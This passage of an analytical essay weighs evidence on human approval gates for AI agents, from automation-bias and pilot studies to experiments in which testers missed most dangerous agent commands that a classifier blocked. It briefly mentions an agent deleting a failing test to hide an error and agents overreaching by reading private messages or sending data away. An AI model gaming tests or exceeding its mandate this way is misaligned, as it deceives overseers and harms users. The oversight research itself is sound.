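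For example, an experiment might compare three aids and find that people did worse after losing the most automated one than after losing either of the other two, which tied. All three pairs of aids differ in automation. Two of the pairs also differ in score, and in both, the more automated aid has the worse score. Tau is therefore −2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about −0.82.

The table gives the averages across experiments.

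| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

The evidence that automation helps with routine work is strong, but the evidence that it harms situation awareness and performance after a return to manual control is weaker. Of the nine experiments on return to manual control, five found that more automation made performance worse, three found almost no relation and one found a modest improvement. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no relation and two found a gain. Both gains came from experiments by Endsley and Kaber, including the one with the coloured boxes.

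The significance tests were also one-sided, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, and neither the manual-control nor the situation-awareness result would pass the usual 5% threshold. Researchers who looked for the same trade-off with operators in nuclear simulators did not find it.

These averages also measure how consistently the results point one way, not how large the effects are. An experiment with two conditions scores −1 whether the significant difference between them is small or large, so a tau of −.337 doesn't mean that people performed a third worse.

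None of the meta-analysis's figures estimates how often people at an approval gate approve a bad proposal. "Return to manual control" means doing the job by hand after the automation has broken down completely. The meta-analysis did count following wrong advice, but grouped it with memory tests and questionnaires under situation awareness.

### The boundary between analysis and action

The researchers then examined only the six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that also selects actions. In these, average tau rose to +.68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for return to manual control. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine selects actions for them, as the passive-processing account predicts. Where taking over by hand is a serious concern, they recommended keeping people involved in both selecting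 and carrying out actions.

Nearly every agent with an approval gate is past this boundary, because it has already selected its action when it asks for approval. A read-only agent that reports what is filling a disk and leaves the engineer to decide what to delete would not have crossed it.

The −.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks because, judging by the scores for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured the return to manual control, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. One of them, by Manzey and colleagues, is the three-aid example above.

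In one experiment, 56 engineering students learned to run the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and were then divided into four groups. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that diagnosed faults, the third had one that also listed the right actions, and the fourth had one that also carried out those actions once the participant confirmed the diagnosis and plan. When the aids were withdrawn, the second and third groups controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start, while the fourth did slightly worse.

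In this experiment, having the machine choose actions as well as analyse the situation made no measurable difference to manual control. Manual control suffered only when the machine also carried out the actions. The other Berlin experiment compared its less automated aid with one that carried out the actions, so it can't separate the effect of choosing actions from that of carrying them out. The evidence suggests that people lose practice at what they no longer do by hand. That is a good reason for engineers to keep doing some migrations themselves, but it gives little indication of whether they will refuse a harmful one.

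### Approving a wrong diagnosis

The same experiment includes the closest laboratory match to plan approval. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid misdiagnosed the nineteenth fault. The aid had not broken down, and its wrong diagnosis looked like all the others. The researchers had warned participants that the aid could err and told them to check each diagnosis, and participants could reach the readings that contradicted the wrong one in a few clicks.

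Eighteen of the 42 participants with an aid (43%) accepted its wrong diagnosis, while only 1 of the 14 without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. The rates for the three aids were 43%, 50% and 36%. The aid that acted on confirmation had the lowest rate, but the differences were not significant, so how much the aid did beyond diagnosis seems to have mattered little.

This result should lower confidence in approval gates, because the reviewers faced a plausible wrong proposal, had evidence available and knew how to check. Participants with an aid still made fewer errors than those without one. Unaided participants misdiagnosed about 9% of ordinary faults, so they averaged roughly 1.7 wrong diagnoses each over all 19 faults, compared with about 0.4 for aided participants. Most of the benefit came from the aid being right, and human checking removed only about half of the remaining errors.

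Of the 18 participants who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect it. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the numbers did not fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

Manzey and colleagues investigated this in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the aid that acted on confirmation. They stopped the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis and asked participants what they had seen. Eleven people had accepted the diagnosis. Six had not checked all the readings, and four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. The remaining person knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed the aid anyway.

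Both experiments suggest that inattention causes far more errors than deliberately trusting the machine over the evidence. They also suggest that an audit log showing a reviewer opened a list of changes is weak evidence that they checked it. Giving these participants more time might not have helped, because they had already looked at the evidence. A gate that requires the reviewer to state something from the evidence, such as how many files a command will delete, might help more, though these experiments didn't test that.

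Participants also skipped more checks when checking took more effort. They made nearly all of the checks that needed only two readings. Some faults could be confirmed only by changing a setting and watching what happened, and for these the group with the most automated aid skipped more of the procedure than the others. The equivalent for an agent would be a reviewer who reads a command but doesn't try it on a copy of the data. Software could run that trial automatically and display the result beside the request.

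### Searching for rare targets

Experiments on visual search give the most direct evidence that rarity itself increases misses. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, so the increase came from how people searched and responded.

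Later work found the same pattern among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test mammograms into the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When the radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared, because searchers who had got used to answering "no" often realised their mistake a moment later. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that many misses remained in harder searches, even when people could correct them. Letting reviewers withdraw an approval within a few seconds of giving it would therefore probably catch some errors, mostly the obvious ones.

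The prevalence effect may well occur in agent oversight too, because a reviewer of agents also makes many separate yes-or-no decisions and the right answer is nearly always the same. The size of the effect is harder to predict. A weapon is visible in an X-ray image, but a command may be harmful only because of something that isn't on the screen, such as the lack of a backup. Rarity may affect failures to understand a target differently from failures to find one.

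### Training people with failures

If a steady record of success makes people complacent, seeing the machine fail might make them check it more. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students and the same kind of life-support simulation. All the students heard that the diagnostic aid could fail. During training, half also experienced two faults for which it gave no alarm.

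In the test that followed, the aid again failed to raise an alarm. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The difference had almost disappeared by the second missing alarm, because by then both groups had experienced a failure.

At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. This time the training made no difference, and 74% of all participants accepted it. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch more closely for missing alarms, so their distrust was limited to the function they had seen fail.

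When the failure in training matches the later one, the benefit can be large. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave half of the participants a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the other 44. Those who had seen the early error regained most of their trust in the aid after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything.

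A company could apply this to approval gates by occasionally sending reviewers a harmless test request that looks dangerous and telling them afterwards whether they caught it. This is one of the more promising remedies, and it would also raise the share of requests that reviewers should refuse. But the effect is specific to the kind of failure practised. Practice at spotting commands that delete the wrong folder may not help a reviewer notice one that sends customer records to an outside address, so the tests would need to cover each kind of harm that the gate is meant to stop.

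### From a control panel to an agent's request

Sessions of a few hours are weak evidence of how people behave after months of daily approvals. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, and if anything were slightly less likely. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment didn't test what happens after 2,000. In an experiment with coding agents, detection declined within a single session.

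Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. The three with experts showed no clearly different pattern, which makes the lack of experienced participants less of a concern, though three experiments could easily fail to reveal a difference. Expertise probably matters more for overseeing agents, because not every user can read their commands.

The experimental task was harder than approving an agent's request because participants had other tasks to do and the oxygen level kept drifting while they thought. The gauge-monitoring results suggest that people should do considerably better when the agent waits for their decision and they have nothing else to do.

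In other ways the experiments were easier than overseeing an agent. The life-support simulation had nine possible faults, each with known symptoms, and the right readings always identified the fault. An agent's plan can be wrong in ways that nobody has listed in advance. Students could also check the aid against readings that came directly from the simulated capsule. A reviewer who relies on the agent's own account of the server lacks that check, and would probably miss errors more often than the aided students, 43% of whom missed one despite having it.

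## Simulator studies with pilots, dispatchers and plant operators

The students in laboratory experiments had used their machines for only a few hours, so experienced operators might catch errors that the students missed. To find out, researchers have put working pilots and plant operators in simulators of the aircraft and plants they know. These studies are few and small because they are expensive, but one tested an arrangement very similar to an approval gate.

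### Pilots who had to consent

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). The pilots could accept or refuse what the automation proposed to do. Each descent contained a different conflict, so a pilot who accepted every proposal would have made a mistake on every descent.

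Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break a regulation or be impossible to follow, as with an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an undesirable way.

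Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when time was short. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected.

A pilot can find a goal conflict by comparing the clearance with something they already know, such as the aircraft's altitude, but to find an implementation conflict they have to predict what the software will do with a clearance that looks acceptable. Olson and Sarter concluded from the pilots' performance and spoken comments that the systems gave poor feedback and that pilots had trouble predicting what the systems would do.

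Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes how the 757's flight management computer deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, which needs a new descent path. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply, and the crew may break one without realising. Pilots often fail to notice the deletion because they check the displays for the changes they expect. That habit probably helps them notice when the automation does too little, because a change they expect is then missing.

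Plan approval creates the same difficulty. Suppose an agent's plan includes upgrading a payment library. The aim is reasonable, but the upgrade also replaces a second library that another program needs, and nothing in the plan would lead a reviewer to ask about it. Plan approval should therefore catch bad aims more reliably than bad execution. Action approval helps only partly, because the text of a command may not show everything it will change. A trial run on a copy of the system could give the reviewer a list of all the changes to check, including those nobody asked for.

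The pilots were experts and met a conflict in every descent, so neither inexperience nor the rarity of conflicts can explain these misses. Flying the aircraft competed for their attention, but a pilot who doesn't know that the computer deletes altitude restrictions won't discover it just by paying closer attention. This is evidence that even experienced reviewers can miss common problems because they don't have the right expectations.

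### What made detection worse

Some of the pilots had a system that automatically loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers. Olson reports that these pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, they responded late or tried to fix the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty.

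This supports the passive-processing account, since entering an altitude by hand probably makes a pilot think about it. An agent always enters its own commands. Making the reviewer type a folder's name before the agent deletes it might restore a little of that thinking, although people can copy a name without thinking about it.

But more automation doesn't always reduce awareness. Olson also cites research by Hahn and Hansman suggesting that pilots freed from the details of controlling the aircraft may keep better track of their overall route and its hazards. An engineer who doesn't have to write each command may similarly have more attention left to judge whether the migration is a good idea.

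Nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a computer page containing the evidence of an error still missed it. Olson blames the page's layout, which was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Some of the students in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues also looked at the evidence without noticing what it meant, but their problem seems to have been inattention. A clearer page should therefore help the pilots more than the students.

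Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also attributes poor detection partly to high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation. The first fits the usual account of complacency, but the second is the opposite of what that account predicts. Perhaps pilots who distrust automation use it less and so know less about how it behaves. If so, warning reviewers not to trust an agent may do less good than teaching them what its tools do.

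Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were less likely than both newer and more experienced pilots to notice inappropriate behaviour by the automation. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it. With only 30 pilots, the groups must have been small, so this pattern may not be reliable.

### Why pilots prefer consent

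In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots by the same researchers, pilots strongly preferred management by consent to automation that can act without their approval, most often citing control as the reason. Yet 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point. Consent gives pilots control only over the actions they understand, and the simulator results suggest that they often approve actions they don't understand.

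The pilots were more inclined to favour management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not very critical. Spending less effort on approving unimportant tasks makes sense, but time pressure makes consent less reliable without making the automation any safer. An engineer close to a deadline has a good reason to turn off an agent's approval requests, and very little time to watch what it does afterwards.

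Pilots in an earlier survey by Olson and Sarter also reported problems overriding automation. More than 75% of these problems involved reprogramming it, while taking manual control was much less of a problem. This supports the idea that a reviewer's willingness to refuse depends partly on how hard it is to give the machine a better instruction.

### Bad routes and second opinions

In 1994, Layton, Smith and McCoy studied pilots using a complex flight-planning aid. Olson reports that when the aid did not account for where hazardous weather was heading, the pilots often followed its risky suggestions. They had the authority to refuse, but Olson argues that people have less of that authority in practice when they cannot judge whether a machine's decision is valid.

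This is probably the cockpit finding most similar to a reviewer approving an agent's bad plan. The route's weakness was something the aid had left out, so a pilot who checked only what the aid showed might find nothing wrong. A reviewer could likewise understand every step of a database migration and miss that it has no backup. Reviewers need to know what a good plan should contain to ask what is missing, and a polished plan does little to prompt that question.

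A second person could approve important requests, as one pilot confirms what the other has entered. Olson, drawing on a 1998 paper by Mosier and Skitka about automation bias in teams, writes that the second crew member catches relatively few errors. Both pilots have much the same picture of the situation and the automation.

A second reviewer's value therefore depends heavily on how independent they are of the first. If two reviewers each missed 30% of harmful requests, and their misses were unrelated, 9% would get past both. If the second reviewer caught one in ten of the requests that the first had missed, 27% would get through. Olson proposes making more use of people outside the cockpit, such as air traffic controllers and dispatchers. For an agent, that could mean asking someone who has looked at the server directly instead of showing the same summary to another engineer.

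### The decision to step in

Under management by exception, a supervisor does not have to approve every action but still has to decide when to intervene. Dekker and Woods examined this decision in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), for a proposed air traffic system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would take over only in exceptional situations.

The researchers gathered four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot around a mock-up of a future radar screen. They gave the participants rules for the proposed system and described an incident in which an aircraft lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting, just after it began to climb. Two streams of traffic crossed in the same area.

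One controller suggested taking control of all the incoming aircraft, but others objected that this would cause a scramble. Having every pilot announce their intentions would have overloaded the controllers with messages. The group then considered controlling only the nearest aircraft, which would have mixed controlled and independent traffic in the same airspace. A general warning seemed little use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Finally, one controller pointed out that the other pilots would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own displays, which left the controllers with no role.

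Dekker and Woods describe a double bind for air traffic controllers deciding when to intervene. If controllers intervene early, they have little evidence to justify it and may have to restrict many aircraft. If they wait, they know which aircraft are in danger but have little time to help. An alarm only shifts the decision to whoever sets its threshold, and it typically sounds too early or too late. Practice may not help much, because a successful early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary.

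The six participants found the decision difficult even with time to discuss it, which reveals a dilemma but doesn't establish how common it is. The session used static radar pictures and had no time limit, so it can't show how often controllers would fail in live traffic.

The dilemma is weaker for one agent working on a copy, because the user can pause it and lose almost nothing. It is stronger if stopping causes damage, as it might halfway through a migration, or if several agents are changing the same system. For these tasks, an approval gate has an advantage over a stop button because the user decides before the change begins. But if software selects which requests need approval, someone again has to choose a threshold.

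Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly, which is an unexpected event in the process, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is in charge is handling events badly. A failed software test is an anomaly, and an agent deleting the test to make the error disappear is an exception. Detecting the failed test is easy to automate, but judging the agent's response usually requires someone who understands why the test was there.

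### Nuclear crews and the missing trade-off

The main evidence against extending the laboratory findings to professionals comes from nuclear power. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operating crews in a full-scope plant simulator. If the effect held, more automation should have reduced workload but also reduced situation awareness and worsened performance when something failed.

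The crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system in four conditions, ranging from manual procedures to the most automated version of the software. Eight crews worked in each condition, and the design compared each crew with itself across conditions. The failure was a valve that did not close.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports the results below for what appears to be the same experiment. The effect size is partial eta squared, the share of variation associated with automation after removing variation from other sources in the analysis.

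| Measure | Result as automation increased | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant effect | Not given |
| Task performance | No significant effect | Not given |
| Situation awareness | Improved | 0.30 |
| Workload | No significant effect | Not given |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worsened | 0.41 |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties | More difficulty | 0.20 |

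The improvement in situation awareness is less certain than its effect size suggests. The figure of 0.30 comes from a test for a straight-line trend, as Jamieson and Skraaning explain in their exchange with Kaber. The overall comparison of the four conditions had an *F* value of 2.68, with 3 and 63 degrees of freedom, and was right at the usual 5% threshold. These figures imply a much smaller effect:

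(3 × 2.68) ÷ (3 × 2.68 + 63) ≈ 0.11

Jamieson and Skraaning also discuss an earlier experiment with automated procedures in a French simulator. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the software. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them as mostly engineers in one passage and as licensed operators in another, so the experiment is weaker evidence about professional crews.

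In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when systems failed. The researchers had experts examine 17 events in which operators were probably out of the loop, and concluded that the expected loss of performance did not occur. The study was exploratory and also varied staffing, displays and scenario complexity, so it can't isolate the effect of automation.

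Tao, however, compared paper, electronic and computer-based nuclear procedures, and found that more automation improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered situation awareness. Nuclear procedures are therefore not a consistent exception to the laboratory pattern.

### The exchange with Kaber

Before the 2019 article appeared, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued with David Kaber about whether levels of automation were a useful basis for design. Kaber thought the existing models were useful despite their weaknesses and better than anything else designers had, and he wanted researchers to develop more detailed ones. He was not objecting to Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator study.

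Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the lack of a replacement does not make a poor model useful, and that adding detail won't fix a model whose basic concept is wrong. They cited a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had abandoned rigid levels of automation. Pilots could combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other features in ways that did not form a single scale.

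The researchers also had trouble ranking automation themselves. In a reanalysis of a 1998 experiment, they tried to check how experts had classified six realistic plant scenarios by amount of automation. They counted the activity of automatic devices, measured how long the devices ran and compared this with the operators' manual work. Depending on the calculation, they could get almost any ranking. This is a serious problem for a theory that predicts what happens as the amount of automation increases, although researchers can still compare versions of one system that differ in obvious ways.

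Kaber and his critics agreed that researchers needed more evidence from realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning's table includes the four studies in the 2014 meta-analysis that had no student participants. Only one of them, a study of air traffic controllers, has a result for manual performance after automation failed, and it found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation. This single result is little evidence for or against a general rule for professionals.

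### Whether the nuclear study was a proper test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that in the 2019 study the plant had failed while the procedure software kept working. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the software to become unavailable or recommend a wrong step. Working software might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve, and more capable software might help them more.

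They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the answers may have reflected general knowledge of the plant rather than awareness of what was happening at the time.

Another objection was that the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures. But the earlier table by Jamieson and Skraaning classifies task performance in what appears to be the same experiment as routine performance, and leaves the entry for failure performance empty. The experiment could still be useful, but it is hard to treat as a clear test of a trade-off between routine and failure performance.

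Wickens and colleagues thought that the operators' own ratings deserved more weight because they did fit the predicted pattern. Operators may dislike a system that does them no harm, but experienced operators may also notice a problem that a short experiment does not make severe enough to affect their performance. Their ratings are a reason to look for such a problem, but can't establish that it leads to missed failures.

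Jamieson and Skraaning replied that null results can be informative and that they suspected the predicted effects were trivially small outside the laboratory. They later argued that experiments defined automation failure too narrowly. In real accidents, automation may behave as designed while a faulty sensor gives it bad data. This is a good reason to study failures beyond the software, but in the 2019 experiment, as Wickens and colleagues describe it, the faulty valve did not cause the software to give bad advice.

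### What eight crews can show

The number of crews limits what the lack of an effect on performance can mean. Suppose that eight crews each work with the least and the most automated versions, and that researchers compare the two scores with an ordinary paired test. The standard deviation measures how much the change in score varies between crews. The chances of detecting a real loss would be roughly as follows:

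| True average loss | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 23% |
| 0.8 standard deviations | 50% |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 82% |

Even if the average scores were identical, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.84 standard deviations in each direction. A sample of this size could easily miss a moderate loss, although the real experiment had four conditions, so its power would differ. The questionnaires probably had more power, since their degrees of freedom are consistent with ratings from about 22 individual operators.

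The meta-analysis also did not estimate how large the decline in performance was, so it offers no precise prediction for the nuclear result to contradict. The results from eight crews are some evidence against a very large and consistent loss in this task, but they can't show that professionals are immune to the problem or distinguish a trivial loss from one that would matter in a plant.

For approval gates, the kind of failure tested matters more than the sample size. A larger version of the same experiment would better estimate how automation affects a crew's response to a broken valve, but it still wouldn't measure how often operators approve a harmful recommendation. The null result is a good reason to doubt that a high degree of automation always makes experts perform worse, but little reason to trust them to catch an agent's bad plan.

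### Choosing the closer comparison

The cockpit consent experiment is closer than the nuclear experiment to the case where an agent writes a plan and asks someone to approve it. The pilots had to find a fault in an instruction or in how the automation would carry it out, whereas in the nuclear experiment the software worked correctly and the fault was in the equipment.

Some work with agents is more like work in a control room. For example, an agent might follow a tested procedure for restarting a server, one step at a time, while an engineer watches for a failing disk. The engineer knows what each step should do and can check the server's own readings. The nuclear study suggests that more help with the procedure would not necessarily make an expert in this position worse at dealing with the disk.

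Reviewers without a deadline should do better than hurried pilots, although pilots had trouble finding conflicts even without heavy time pressure. Extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it to find out what the agent's action will do.

Reviewers could know the system they oversee better or worse than pilots know theirs. An agent's plan may be new, but the commands in it may be old and well documented, so an engineer who has used them for years could predict their effects better than a pilot could predict those of an obscure flight computer feature. Someone who has never used a command line would be much worse off than the pilot.

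Olson recommends that designers display what automation will do next and why, and draw attention to important changes. Because people monitor running automation poorly, Olson also recommends that procedures focus on finding errors while someone is giving the instructions. That supports checking an agent's plan before it starts. But the 757 pilots were already checking at about that point, and the conflicts they missed most often were in what the automation would do after they agreed.

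## Experiments on approving agents' commands and plans

Since 2025, researchers have also tested people overseeing language-model agents, so some of the evidence no longer depends on a comparison with pilots or plant operators. In these experiments, people reviewed single commands before they ran, plans before they started, or work after it was done. Human reviewers did worst in the largest experiment, which tested single commands.

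### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. This led to approval fatigue, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier instead checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

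Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

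The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), a miss rate of about 86%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). With so many testers, chance would move the human miss rate by only about two percentage points either way. If a reviewer with this miss rate handled 50 requests a day, one in 1,000 of them harmful, a harmful request would get through about every 23 working days, compared with every 20 if nobody reviewed the requests.

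Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness or habit built up during the session was probably not the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Shorter sessions would therefore prevent only a small part of the misses.

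### What a second check adds

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 6 more commands than using the classifier alone. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
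| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, but people would have had to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions.

Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught and 5.2% of the 116 that it missed. If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have stopped 13.6% of the commands in both groups, including about 16 of the 116. A gap as large as the observed one would then arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments, if each session counts as a separate trial.

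The most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both, much as two pilots can share the same mistaken picture of a flight. But the dependence between their errors explains only part of the poor result. Even with fully independent errors, the human gate would have stopped only 16 additional commands instead of 6, because the testers refused so few commands of any kind.

Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used, which is a reason for caution about the overlap. If many testers saw the same few commands, the 116 misses could come from a handful of ones that happened to be hard for people too, and another set might show a different pattern.

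The experiment also didn't test the job people have in auto mode. When the classifier blocks a command, Claude may try another approach or ask the user to permit the command. The software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Someone who answers a few questions about commands the classifier has already flagged has a strong reason to read them, and might do much better than the testers, who saw one dangerous prompt among many routine ones.

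### Whether the result would hold in real work

The testers were not risking their own code, so on Moray's account of rational checking they had little reason to read each prompt closely. Some may have recognised that the command was dangerous and not cared. The testers also knew less about the project than its owner would, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

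Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. These are self-reports, and approving a routine command quickly is often reasonable, but the answers suggest that people don't read every prompt even when the code is their own.

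Even if real stakes tripled the share of dangerous commands that people refused, to about 41%, people would still miss more than five times as many as the classifier did.

More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier or the testers wrongly blocked safe commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands but been useless. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier Anthropic figures for real traffic, where the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions and missed 17% of those it should have stopped. The low rate of wrong blocks makes it unlikely that the classifier reached 89% just by refusing a great deal, but the figures come from different commands and an earlier version. There is no such figure for the testers, so the experiment can't show whether they were unable to recognise danger or just very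 reluctant to refuse.

Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing was random, the long run of earlier prompts probably caused the decline during sessions. If it depended on how the session went, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through quickly from the beginning, and the decline would partly reflect differences between testers.

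Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to support making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be useful, though the gap is too wide for small design choices to explain. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### When people expect harmful requests

People caught far more in a public browser game where they approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed roughly one in three of them.

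Some players caught threats by refusing nearly everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt. Players missed 12% of blatantly destructive commands and about a third of those that went beyond the task or could send data away. They did worst when the harmful part was visible only in the agent's log, just above the prompt, missing 52.5% of these threats compared with 28.4% of similar ones that weren't disguised this way. This suggests that many players read the command but not the text around it.

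The game and Anthropic's experiment differ in so many ways that the gap between their results can't be used to measure the effect of any single cause. Players chose to play, many probably because they were interested in security, and they could play again after seeing the threats. They knew the game tested whether they could spot harmful commands. Threats were also far more common in the game, where the odds that a command was safe were about 2 to 1, compared with 49 to 1 for a tester who saw one dangerous prompt in 50. By the rule for the best threshold, that difference alone should make the tester demand about 25 times as much evidence before refusing.

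In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%) and wrongly denied about 6% of the actions the task required. They spent under eight seconds on each action on average.

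These two rates allow a rough estimate of how well people could tell overreach from required actions. In the signal-detection model with two bell curves of equal width, refusing 60% of overreach and 6% of required actions means that the curves lie about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If overreach became rare and the same people grew so reluctant to refuse that they refused only one required action in 200, they would stop about 22% of the overreach, even if they could still tell the actions apart equally well. A change in the threshold for refusing could therefore explain much of the difference between results like these and Anthropic's, though the people and the actions differed too.

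Yan's 40% isn't quite a miss rate, because overreach isn't always harmful and some of those approvals were decisions to accept extra help. As *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes, someone answering a permission request has to judge both what an operation would do and whether it fits the task they delegated. Most people allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few would mind. Only about a fifth allowed it to announce publicly that they were travelling.

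### Asking fewer questions

If rarity and repetition make people approve too readily, prompting them less often should help. Yan's other two groups partly tested this. In one, a model approved 8 of the required actions and passed the other 10 actions to the person, including all 7 overreaching ones. This raised the share of overreaching actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%, but people still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than when they saw every action. Overreach was already common in this experiment, so the result doesn't rule out a large benefit where one request in 1,000 is harmful. But it suggests that filtering won't help much when people approve an action because they think it's useful.

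The remaining group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only about 40% of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than the people who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

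Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The design can't confirm this, because the rules determined which prompts each person saw, and Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. Participants in all three groups reported that they felt highly in control, but as with the airline pilots who preferred management by consent, this feeling was a poor indicator of how much they stopped.

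### Plans that look right

Plan approval might avoid some of these problems, since a plan arrives once and gives the reviewer something to think about. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different way of doing the work, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people can find faults in plans.

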